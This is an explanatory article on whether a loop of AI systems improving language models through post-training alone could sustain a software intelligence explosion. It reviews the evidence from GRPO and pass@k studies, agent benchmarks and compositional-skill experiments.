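# Limits on AI self-improvement through post-training alone

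## What is a self-improvement loop limited to post-training?

In a self-improvement loop limited to post-training, an AI system finds better ways to do the later stages of a language model's training, and the improved model then continues the search. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, happens only once. AI agents can already run much of the later training with little human help. The loop might speed up as each improvement helps the model find the next, or it might soon reach a limit set by pretraining. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from one small example, a model learning arithmetic.

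### How a model learns arithmetic

Pretraining takes a network whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are random and trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The result is called the base model. A model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, which also takes most of the computing power. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, documents the whole process for six open models. The team pretrained the largest one on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

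A base model continues text. Given "17 × 24 =", it may write the correct answer, 408, or a wrong one, such as 398. It may also go on to a second exercise, because exercises on the web tend to come in lists. Post-training is all further training of the base model, and it comes in two main kinds.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. A developer collects, say, ten thousand multiplication problems with worked solutions (17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408), and training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write each token of those solutions. Developers call this distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples.

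Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't require example answers. The model writes its own attempts, or rollouts, each rollout earns a reward, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For arithmetic, a few lines of code can assign the rewards by comparing the final number with the correct answer, 408. RL with an automatic check like this is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The K2 Team used the same basic method on much longer tasks, in which the model acts in a coding sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scores the outcome.

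Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn those rewards into training. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO scores each attempt, or rollout, against the others. Suppose two of eight rollouts reach 408, the right answer to 17 × 24. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a right rollout scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. After enough training, the model might get the problem right seven times in eight.

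Because of the subtraction, the model learns nothing from a problem when every rollout is wrong. If all eight rollouts for 4,817 × 9,263 are wrong, for example, every score is zero. RL of this kind therefore works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally. This makes it reasonable to suspect that RL mostly does sharpening, which means making answers the model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

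### The steps of the loop

An agent, here, is a language model running inside code that gives it tools and memory and lets it keep working until a task is done. That surrounding code is the harness. One full turn of a post-training loop would go like this:

1. The agent proposes a recipe: which data to use, which training methods and settings, in what order, and from which checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) to start.
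2. It runs the recipe and gets a new checkpoint.
3. A fixed set of tests scores the checkpoint.
4. The agent keeps the better model, records what happened, and uses the record to choose its next recipe.
5. The better model becomes the researcher that proposes the next round of recipes.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, automated the first four steps. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. They raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, about level with the vendor's own instruction-tuned version. The fifth step is missing because Claude, rather than the newly trained model, designs the next campaign. Training the small model does not improve Claude, so repeating the process would leave the researcher unchanged. Zhou and colleagues present their work as a weaker form of recursive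 self-improvement that people can measure today.

A strong agent training a weak model therefore does not close the loop, however little human help it needs. A closed loop would start with a base model, B, and M₁, the first post-trained version of B that can do useful research. M₁ would look for a recipe that produces a better version, M₂, either by starting again from B or by training M₁ further. M₂ would then look for a recipe for M₃, and so on, while B never changes. The gains compound only if they include getting better at designing recipes. A recipe that makes M₂ better than M₁ at multiplication, but not at designing recipes, does not help M₂ find M₃.

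The literature uses "closing the loop" in more than one sense. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call a loop closed when the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. By that test, a strong agent tuning a weak model unsupervised could count as closed. But what matters for an explosion is whether the product of one round does the research in the next. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop closer to this, in which an outer loop rewrites an agent's code and each accepted rewrite is the starting point for the next. But that code is the agent's harness, so rewriting it isn't post-training, and the rewritten agent doesn't do the next round of rewriting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reserves "closing the loop" for agents that build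 and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve future versions of Claude. The essay's timeline dates that stage "20XX?".

### Why post-training matters for an intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress that comes from AI's own software research, with the stock of computing hardware held fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025) use the term this way in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, holding hardware constant to ask whether software alone could sustain a feedback loop. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as one in which better AI systems amount to a larger and more capable research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Models of acceleration are used to estimate whether this feedback is strong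 enough to overcome diminishing returns. If it is, years of advances could fit into months or less.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) counts everything except additional computing power as software, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the harness and techniques applied while a model runs. A loop limited to post-training works on only one part of that list, so it could fail even if a broader software explosion, with new architectures and pretraining runs, went ahead.

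This part is singled out because of how long it takes. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected growth to stop at around nine months, because beyond that a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. If every generation of AI researchers has to wait for a run of that length before its successor exists, its thinking speed is no longer the limit on progress.

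Chan and colleagues name repeated post-training of the same model as a possible way around the delay of retraining from scratch, along with more efficient training, but say it is unclear how far these approaches can go. Eth and Davidson had already listed shorter fine-tuning phases, better harnesses and better prompts among the ways to keep progress going without lengthy training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a self-described rough note, judged that an intelligence explosion would probably not run its course in under ten months if training runs still took about three months at the outset. It allowed that large gains from post-training and from running models more cheaply could change this, but left those gains out of its model. These analyses mostly treat the workaround as a caveat and don't estimate how much progress it would bring.

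Limiting the loop to post-training could save time. Post-training the K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model took 13.3 days, with 8.6 spent on SFT and 4.7 on RL. That is much shorter than three months, though the comparison is loose because the two figures describe different models. Smaller models aren't always faster to post-train, and the team's 7-billion-parameter model took 14.1 days. The time saved may also be shrinking. Eth and Davidson saw signs in early 2025 that fine-tuning was becoming both longer and more central to what models can do. As more of a model's ability comes from post-training, there is less reason to expect post-training to stay quick.

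### Three versions of the fixed base model

A self-improvement loop limited to post-training must hold the base model fixed, but that restriction doesn't specify what the loop may bring in from outside. People who disagree about the limits of post-training sometimes assume different rules about what it may bring in.

The strictest rule, the checker-only rule, allows only the model's own attempts and a checker. In the arithmetic example, a program draws pairs of numbers at random and marks the answers. Chen and colleagues describe zero-data self-play, in which the model also writes its own problems, starting from only a base model. Under the checker-only rule, the only outside information is whether each answer is right or wrong, so the model has to come across every new method by chance in its own attempts.

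A looser rule also allows public data. If the model has never multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly, a textbook page on long multiplication may teach it the method when many failed attempts could not. Zhou and colleagues used this rule. Their agents could use public datasets, problems they generated, and samples from checkpoints they had trained, but could not call or download any other model.

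The loosest rule also allows a stronger teacher model, which can write as many worked solutions as the student needs for exactly the problems the student gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that Qwen3's vendor describes building its small models by distillation from its own larger flagships. The student's final performance then depends partly on how good the teacher is.

In practice, the public-data rule still allows a good deal of teaching by strong models, because they wrote much of the public training data. Within the first hour, all four of Zhou and colleagues' agents built on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public corpus of reasoning traces that supplied 76 to 87 percent of the public-data rows in each agent's first mixture. The agents could not query a teacher, but they trained largely on what teachers had already written, so their result is weak evidence about how far a model could improve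 with only a checker.

The ceiling is the highest ability that post-training can reach from a given base model with stated data and compute. A looser rule may raise the ceiling but cannot lower it, because it permits everything that the stricter rules do. The teacher rule is probably the least interesting for an intelligence explosion, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from, and a developer that catches up by distillation has not built a model better than the best existing one.

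### Where mid-training blurs the boundary

This definition assumes a clear line between pretraining and post-training, but developers have added mid-training between them. Mid-training is further large-scale training on selected data, usually with the same next-token objective as pretraining. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that it "lacks a standard definition" and define it as any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, such as code or mathematics, with general pretraining data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats it as a separate stage, while *ReMiT* (2026) presents it as the last part of the pretraining pipeline.

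The K2 Team's models show that neither the kind nor the amount of data sharply separates mid-training from post-training. Mid-training took about 1.9 trillion tokens and from the start included recordings of agents at work, which the team could have saved for post-training. The SFT phase of the largest model used 330 billion tokens, slightly more than its last two mid-training stages combined.

What "post-training alone" means for the loop depends on where mid-training ends and post-training begins. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that mid-training should prepare a model for RL by supplying skills it lacks or by making complete solutions common enough to earn a reward. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some checkpoints could reliably carry out every step of a task but still failed to improve under RL, because they never produced a whole solution during training. Modest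 supervision on complete solutions fixed that. An agent free to run another trillion tokens of mid-training could repair many such gaps, though each iteration of the loop would take longer, while an agent limited to fine-tuning and RL has fewer ways to repair them. The narrow definition, in which mid-training is finished before the loop begins, is therefore the harder test of whether post-training alone can sustain progress.

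### Height and speed

Whether the loop could become explosive depends on how high its ceiling is and how fast it approaches that ceiling, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Forethought's model of a software explosion as a whole has one parameter for the distance to the limits of software and others for the pace of progress. The same distinction applies to post-training. A loop that completed a cycle every two weeks but had a low ceiling would deliver a few quick improvements and stop. If each cycle took six months, a loop with a very high ceiling might go far, but slowly enough for ordinary pretraining runs to overtake it. Distance and pace do interact near the ceiling, since in Forethought's model the returns to research fall as software nears its limits, slowing progress well before it reaches them.

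## Do pass@k comparisons show that RL only sharpens the base model?

The best-known evidence for a low ceiling on self-improvement through RL comes from giving a base model many tries at the same problem. A base model that solves one problem in ten on its first try may solve most of them at least once in a few hundred tries. In many experiments, it solves more problems this way than the same model does after RL, given the same number of tries. If RL never enables a model to solve problems its base model couldn't, a self-improvement loop built on RL would seem to have little room to extend the model's abilities. The experimental results hold up fairly well for the models tested, but the inference from them to a low ceiling is much weaker.

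### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. It equals ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and for large k it approaches the share of problems the model has any realistic chance of solving, which researchers call coverage.

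Evaluators don't know p, so they draw n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With three correct answers in ten attempts, for example, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain two wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. The more obvious method, putting c/n in place of p in the first formula, gives 0.51 here and comes out too low on average. When k equals n, there is only one way to choose the attempts, and a problem scores 1 if any attempt was right and 0 otherwise. The far end of a pass@k curve therefore often rests on a single batch of attempts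 per problem.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02, and RL changes these to 0.95 and 0.

| k | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.475 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.934 | 0.500 |

The RL model is about three times as accurate on a single try, but the base model leads from k = 7 onwards. The curves cross because RL eliminated the base model's small chance of solving the second problem. If RL had raised or preserved the success rate on every problem, the curves could never cross. A crossover is therefore good evidence that RL made some problems harder for the model, but it isn't evidence that RL added nothing, because the average can fall even if RL lets the model solve a few new problems.

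### The crossover in mathematics, code and images

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on a wide range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For mathematics, the team used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most of the RL versions came from an open project that had applied GRPO directly to the base models, rewarding only a correct final answer. The team also tested two stronger RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B.

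The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American high-school competition. The team sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME and a few others. The base model and the RL-trained model in each pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples to help the base model.

The RL models led at small k on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Even the stronger RL models, which began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME, eventually fell behind.

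Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code, with RL-trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and in visual mathematics, with one 7-billion-parameter model. Pure RL from a base model tends to be unstable in these areas, so "base" in these comparisons means the model before RL, which had already had some post-training.

To check whether one training method was to blame, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RL algorithms, including GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems. They kept another 821 problems for testing. They also let the GRPO run continue for longer, with these results in percent:

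| Stage of GRPO training | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on new problems and hardly changed coverage. The next 300 improved accuracy mainly on the training problems, and most of the fall in coverage happened during those steps. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had gone through the training set about 29 times. Some of the fall in coverage may be due to overfitting to a small set of problems, which a developer with more problems could avoid.

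The comparison of the six algorithms gives a similar result. On the test problems, three of them finished with slightly higher pass@256 than the base model and three with slightly lower, all within about two points. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six finished slightly higher. These figures support the claim that RL added little coverage better than they support the stronger claim that it reliably reduces coverage.

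### Were the solutions already in the base model?

Since averages can hide gains on individual problems, Yue and colleagues also compared which problems were solved before and after RL. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once before RL and 19 after, all of them among the original 23. In one slice of a coding benchmark, the model solved 23 problems before RL and 20 after, and only one of the 20 was new. Accuracy rose because more problems had success rates near 100 percent and fewer had rates of 10 or 20 percent, even though more had a rate of zero.

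A further test asked whether the base model would find the RL model's solutions surprising. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a solution with tokens y₁ to y_T, written in response to a problem x, it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})),

so a lower number means that the text is more typical of what the model itself would write. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems and drew 16 solutions to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RL version. The base model's perplexity on the RL solutions matched the lower part of the range for its own. In other words, the RL model wrote the kind of solution that the base model already found most natural.

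Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity can hide large drops in a solution's probability because it averages over tokens. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the three that introduce the key idea become 1,000 times less likely, its perplexity rises by only about 2 percent, but the probability of the whole solution falls by a factor of a billion. Low perplexity therefore shows that the RL model's style of reasoning is typical of the base model, but not that the base model would have found the key idea.

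Distillation raised the pass@k curve well above the base model's at every k tested, which RL on the same base model did not do. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The small network therefore had room for better reasoning than it showed after pretraining. RL apparently failed to find that reasoning. A stronger model could teach it, but a frontier model improving itself would have no stronger model to learn from.

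Yue and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space. There are so many possible texts that RL needs the base model's existing tendencies to produce any correct attempts, and attempts that stray far from those tendencies are usually nonsense. Rewarding the correct attempts then strengthens the same tendencies. Programs that learned Go by RL started from scratch and had far fewer possible moves to search, which may be why they discovered strategies nobody had taught them.

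### The same test on agent tasks

Base models' training data contains an enormous amount of mathematics and code but probably far fewer records of agents calling tools and responding to the results, so one might expect post-training to teach more about tool use. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of base and post-trained models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. It used tasks from three benchmarks. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a suitable product on a simulated shopping site, and the other two test multi-step use of software tools.

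Base models often fail such tasks because they write tool calls in the wrong format, so the team gave them a light harness with a simple prompt and a parser that accepted loosely formatted calls. On one tool-use benchmark, this raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15 to 49 percent. The same harness made the post-trained models perform worse, so the team ran those with each benchmark's standard setup.

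With up to 128 rollouts per task, most of the base models again caught up. On WebShop, Gemma-4-31B solved over 85 percent of tasks at least once before post-training and 56 percent after. Its success rates had moved towards the two extremes:

| Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, 128 rollouts per task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
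| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Larger base models caught up with their RL-trained versions in fewer rollouts. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma base model needed about three, while the 4-billion-parameter one had not caught up after 128.

Oh and colleagues summarise each comparison in a single number, the sharpening tax. They first measure how much a model gains from retries with a budget of K rollouts:

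S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)], summed over k from 1 to K − 1.

The tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. In the two-problem example above, S(10) is about 0.18 for the base model and 0.006 for the RL model, so the tax is about 0.18. At K = 128, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

The tax can be positive even when no coverage is lost. Suppose post-training raises the success rate on every task from 50 to 90 percent. With 128 rollouts, both models solve nearly every task, and the post-trained model is better for users. The tax is still positive, because a model that usually succeeds on the first try gains less from retries. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the tax reflects both lost coverage and faster success. The 36 cases are therefore a rough upper bound on how often coverage shrank, and the WebShop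 figures are clearer evidence.

It is also hard to attribute the effect to RL, because the developers of these models haven't fully disclosed their recipes, which may mix SFT, RL and other methods. They haven't disclosed their pretraining data either, and some of the base models may have already been trained on recordings of agents at work, as the K2 Team's models were during mid-training. In their main comparison, Oh and colleagues also switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode, the extended reasoning before an answer. That makes the models easier to compare but leaves out an ability that post-training is often meant to develop.

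### Correct answers by luck

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 12 percent chance of hitting the right one within 128 tries and 64 percent within 1,024. A base model that can rule out most wrong numbers would do even better without solving the problem, so some of its coverage at large k could be luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude the lucky answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to it, are correct. The estimator is the same, but c counts only attempts that meet both conditions. This excludes some attempts that pass@k counts, such as one by Qwen2.5-32B on an AIME problem about a rhombus on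 a hyperbola. Its reasoning wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still led to the right answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each one three times. They reported results under three standards: at least one approval, at least two, and all three. They also manually inspected cases where a problem had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-Pass@K of zero.

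Their main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They reproduced the crossover on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised them.

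Counting only answers with sound reasoning did not show a clear gain from RL on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier benchmarks, the base model solved nearly as many problems by this measure when given enough attempts. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions showed no clear gain in mathematics at large K after further RL, even by this stricter measure. The evidence for a gain from RL is strongest for hard, recent problems and a model that had not yet been trained on another model's solutions.

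On their project website, Yue and colleagues had already answered the general objection about guessing. The same crossover appeared in their coding results, where passing the tests by luck is almost impossible, and on MATH500, where many answers are roots, fractions or formulas. They had also read solutions to the hardest problems, those a model got right less than 5 percent of the time. On the grade-school benchmark, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after they filtered out problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five of six, with a seventh too ambiguous to judge. The RL model had one for four of six.

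That is a handful of AIME problems, and the verdicts depend on how strict the reader is. In one base-model response that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. A reader who cares mainly about the method, which is sound, might accept this solution. Wen and colleagues' checker should reject it, because its instructions mention calculation errors.

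The automatic checker's three verdicts aren't fully independent, because they come from the same model, which may miss the same error three times or repeatedly reject an unfamiliar but valid argument. If it marks a base model down for untidy writing, the gap will look too large. Luck probably explains much of the crossover on AIME, but it can't explain the one in code. Other experiments find that RL raises coverage in code, so the result there seems to depend on the models and the training.

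Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning even when it rewards only answers. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the attempts reason soundly, and that 90 percent of these reach the right answer, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. Normalized by these values, a sound attempt scores about +1.46 on average and an unsound one about −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so this is still sharpening, even if the result is much better than a model that guesses.

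### "Not seen" and "impossible"

A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so the claim that RL finds only what was already in the base model is trivially true. Yue and colleagues reply that the size of the probability matters. With millions of samples, RL might find a correct solution that the base model has a 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 chance of writing, but it almost certainly won't find one with a 1 in 10 billion chance. On this view, the base model "has" a solution if the solution turns up within a practical number of attempts.

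This makes the boundary depend on the sampling budget. If a model fails all 128 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it fails all 1,024, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. The post-trained Gemma model may be able to solve many of the WebShop tasks it "never" solved, but only once in 200 or 1,000 attempts.

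AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with RL, reportedly solved four AIME problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. This weakens the case that RL had created a new ability. But the sharpening view is hard to refute if its defenders can always raise the number of attempts, so a fair test has to fix that number beforehand.

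*MATH-Beyond* comes closer to such a test. The benchmark consists of high-school-level problems chosen because common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve them even with many samples. Two RL-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters also performed poorly on it at k = 1,024. This is evidence that RL has not taken small models far beyond what repeated sampling could reach, but it is weaker evidence about larger models.

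In these studies, RL also often made only a modest number of attempts at each problem during training. The 450-step GRPO run made roughly 230. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and that rate doesn't change, 230 attempts have about a one-in-five chance of including a success. For a solution that appears once in 100,000 tries, the chance is about 0.2 percent. GRPO learns nothing from a problem with no successful attempts, so a run of this size will miss some solutions that a much larger one would find. Yue and colleagues don't claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base, and they leave open whether larger models and more training data would change the result.

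### Lost variety and lost ability

A model may stop solving a problem because it has lost the ability, or because it now makes nearly the same attempt every time. In the second case, sampling differently might recover the solution.

The simplest remedy is a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random each token choice is. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its next-token choices were about as varied as the base model's, which meant going from 0.6 to 0.9 on the AMC23 benchmark. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so a lack of randomness explains only part of the loss. However, more random token choices may not produce more varied methods, since a model could keep changing its wording while trying the same approach each time.

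Changing how the model samples during training can help more. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, and on FrozenLake, in which the player has to cross a grid without falling through holes. Their method raises the temperature on puzzles that the model keeps failing and lowers it on those it has mastered. The results, in percent, are averages over five runs:

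| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO with adjusted temperatures | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

On Sokoban, the adjustment prevented about four-fifths of the loss in coverage, and accuracy also rose. On FrozenLake, it prevented less than a third of the loss. Coverage never exceeded the starting model's, so these runs show that narrowing can be partly avoided, but not that RL expanded the model's abilities.

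A self-improvement loop can also get around the problem by returning to the base model. An agent could sample from the base model when it needs an unusual solution and from the post-trained model when it needs a dependable answer. Oh and colleagues test a similar approach, choosing between the two models for each task. The loop could also restart training from the base model with a better recipe. Narrowing makes a checkpoint less useful for further exploration, but it doesn't lower the limit on self-improvement as long as the developer keeps the base model.

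### Model size and the amount of RL

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by late-2026 standards, and often from short training runs. Yue and colleagues' main results cover models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The longest RL run whose length they report had 832 steps, on 12,000 coding problems. Oh and colleagues' own RL runs had 200 steps, and the length and content of the larger post-training efforts behind the 14 released models are unknown.

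The closest evidence on frontier models is a preliminary test that Yue and colleagues presented in their NeurIPS talk. They tested Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that the French company Mistral released in June 2025, and found the same pattern. They described its reasoning as near the frontier at the time. Mistral had trained it by RL without first having it imitate another model's reasoning, so comparing it with its starting model isolates the effect of RL unusually well. But this is only one model, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far ahead of it. Their developers generally don't release the base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

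The trend with size in the Gemma-4 results gives some reason to expect crossovers at the frontier too. A larger base model has more ways of solving a task and finds them in fewer attempts, so post-training has more variety to remove. But the four Gemma models may have been post-trained differently, and Qwen3.5 models showed much milder sharpening than Gemma-4 models. Oh and colleagues consider it an open question whether heavier RL does more than bring out what the base model can already do. Results from a few hundred steps can't settle that question for a loop that might train for much longer.

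### What reliability is worth

If the pessimistic view is right and RL only makes rare successes reliable, the ceiling would be roughly what the base model can do in a practical number of attempts, which may be far above its usual performance. In the comparison of six algorithms, the best test accuracy after RL was about 28 percent, while the base model's pass@256 was 69 percent. A self-improvement loop that only invented better sharpening methods could therefore more than double the accuracy of those RL models before reaching the base model's pass@256.

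Reliability also removes the need to recognise the one good attempt among many bad ones. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a user with an automatic test can generate a few thousand answers and keep one that passes. Without such a test, the correct answer is of little use because the user can't identify it. In AI research, checking a proposed training recipe may require a training run. A model whose proposals work nine times in ten is a useful researcher, but if only one in 1,000 works, nearly all the computing power used to test them would be wasted.

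The gain is larger still on long tasks. If the base model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes the task about once in 1,000 tries. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 99 percent, the model completes the task 90 percent of the time. With twenty steps, the base model's success rate falls to about one in a million, far too low for any of these pass@k tests to detect, while the trained model still succeeds 82 percent of the time. In a pass@k comparison, RL would then appear to have added a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step.

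Sharpening on short steps can therefore expand what a model achieves on long tasks. Benchmarks of short competition problems mostly won't show this gain, so they are a poor guide to how much RL can improve a model on research projects that take hundreds of steps. But a project stays out of reach if it depends on one step the base model would never find in any practical number of attempts, however reliable the other steps become.

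## Can RL teach a model skills its base model lacked?

RL can help a model complete a long task by making each step more reliable, without teaching it any new step. Whether RL can do more than this depends partly on what counts as a new skill. In small, controlled experiments, RL has taught models to combine skills they had only practised separately, and to take shortcuts that never appeared in their training data. The evidence from general-purpose models is weaker, and few of these experiments show RL producing a method that the model couldn't have built from parts it already had.

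### What counts as a new skill

Researchers use at least three tests to decide whether a skill is new, and a result can pass one and fail another. Suppose a base model can multiply single digits and add, but gets 4,817 × 9,263 wrong 1,000 times in a row.

Under the coverage test, RL has taught something new if the trained model solves problems that the base model fails in some large, fixed number of attempts. For example, the trained model passes if it correctly multiplies 4,817 by 9,263 and the base model fails in every attempt. But the trained model might be using the same method as the base model and making fewer errors at each step, so the test can't distinguish a new method from a more reliable use of an old one.

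The combination test checks whether the model can put known skills together in a way it has never practised. The model passes if, before RL, it had only multiplied digits in some problems and added them in others, and RL gets it to do both in long multiplication. If the base model had already combined them by chance once in every fifty tries, the same result would fail the coverage test.

To pass the strategy test, a model must use a method after RL that appears nowhere in its pretraining data. A model would pass, for example, if every multiplication in the data used long multiplication and it worked out 19 × 21 as 20² − 1² after RL. To apply this test, researchers have to know everything in the pretraining data, which in practice means training a model from scratch.

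### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment around the combination test. They wrote 25 short Python functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names so that a model couldn't guess what each one did. One function, func_16, collapses repeated letters, so "aabb" becomes "ab". Another, func_15, puts each character in quotation marks, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". The model has to predict the output without writing code. Easy problems use one function and harder ones nest several, as in func_15(func_16("aabb")).

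Training had two stages. First, the team showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions, collected its correct solutions to single-function problems, and fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to memorise what each function did. This method, which discards incorrect solutions, is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT). In the second stage, the team kept the definitions hidden and used GRPO to reward correct final outputs. They split the functions into two sets, one for nested training problems and the other for testing, so every nested test problem used functions that the model had never practised nesting.

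| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on problems with four nested functions from about 1 percent to 15 percent, although the model had never trained on more than two.

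The model in the first row of the table is the most informative control. It got about 90 percent of single-function problems right. If chaining functions added no difficulty and its errors were independent, it would get about 81 percent of two-function problems and 73 percent of three-function problems right. It did far worse, so unreliable steps can't have been its main problem. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the errors on three-function problems. Without RL on nested problems, the models mostly ignored the nesting or misread it. After RL on two-function problems, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

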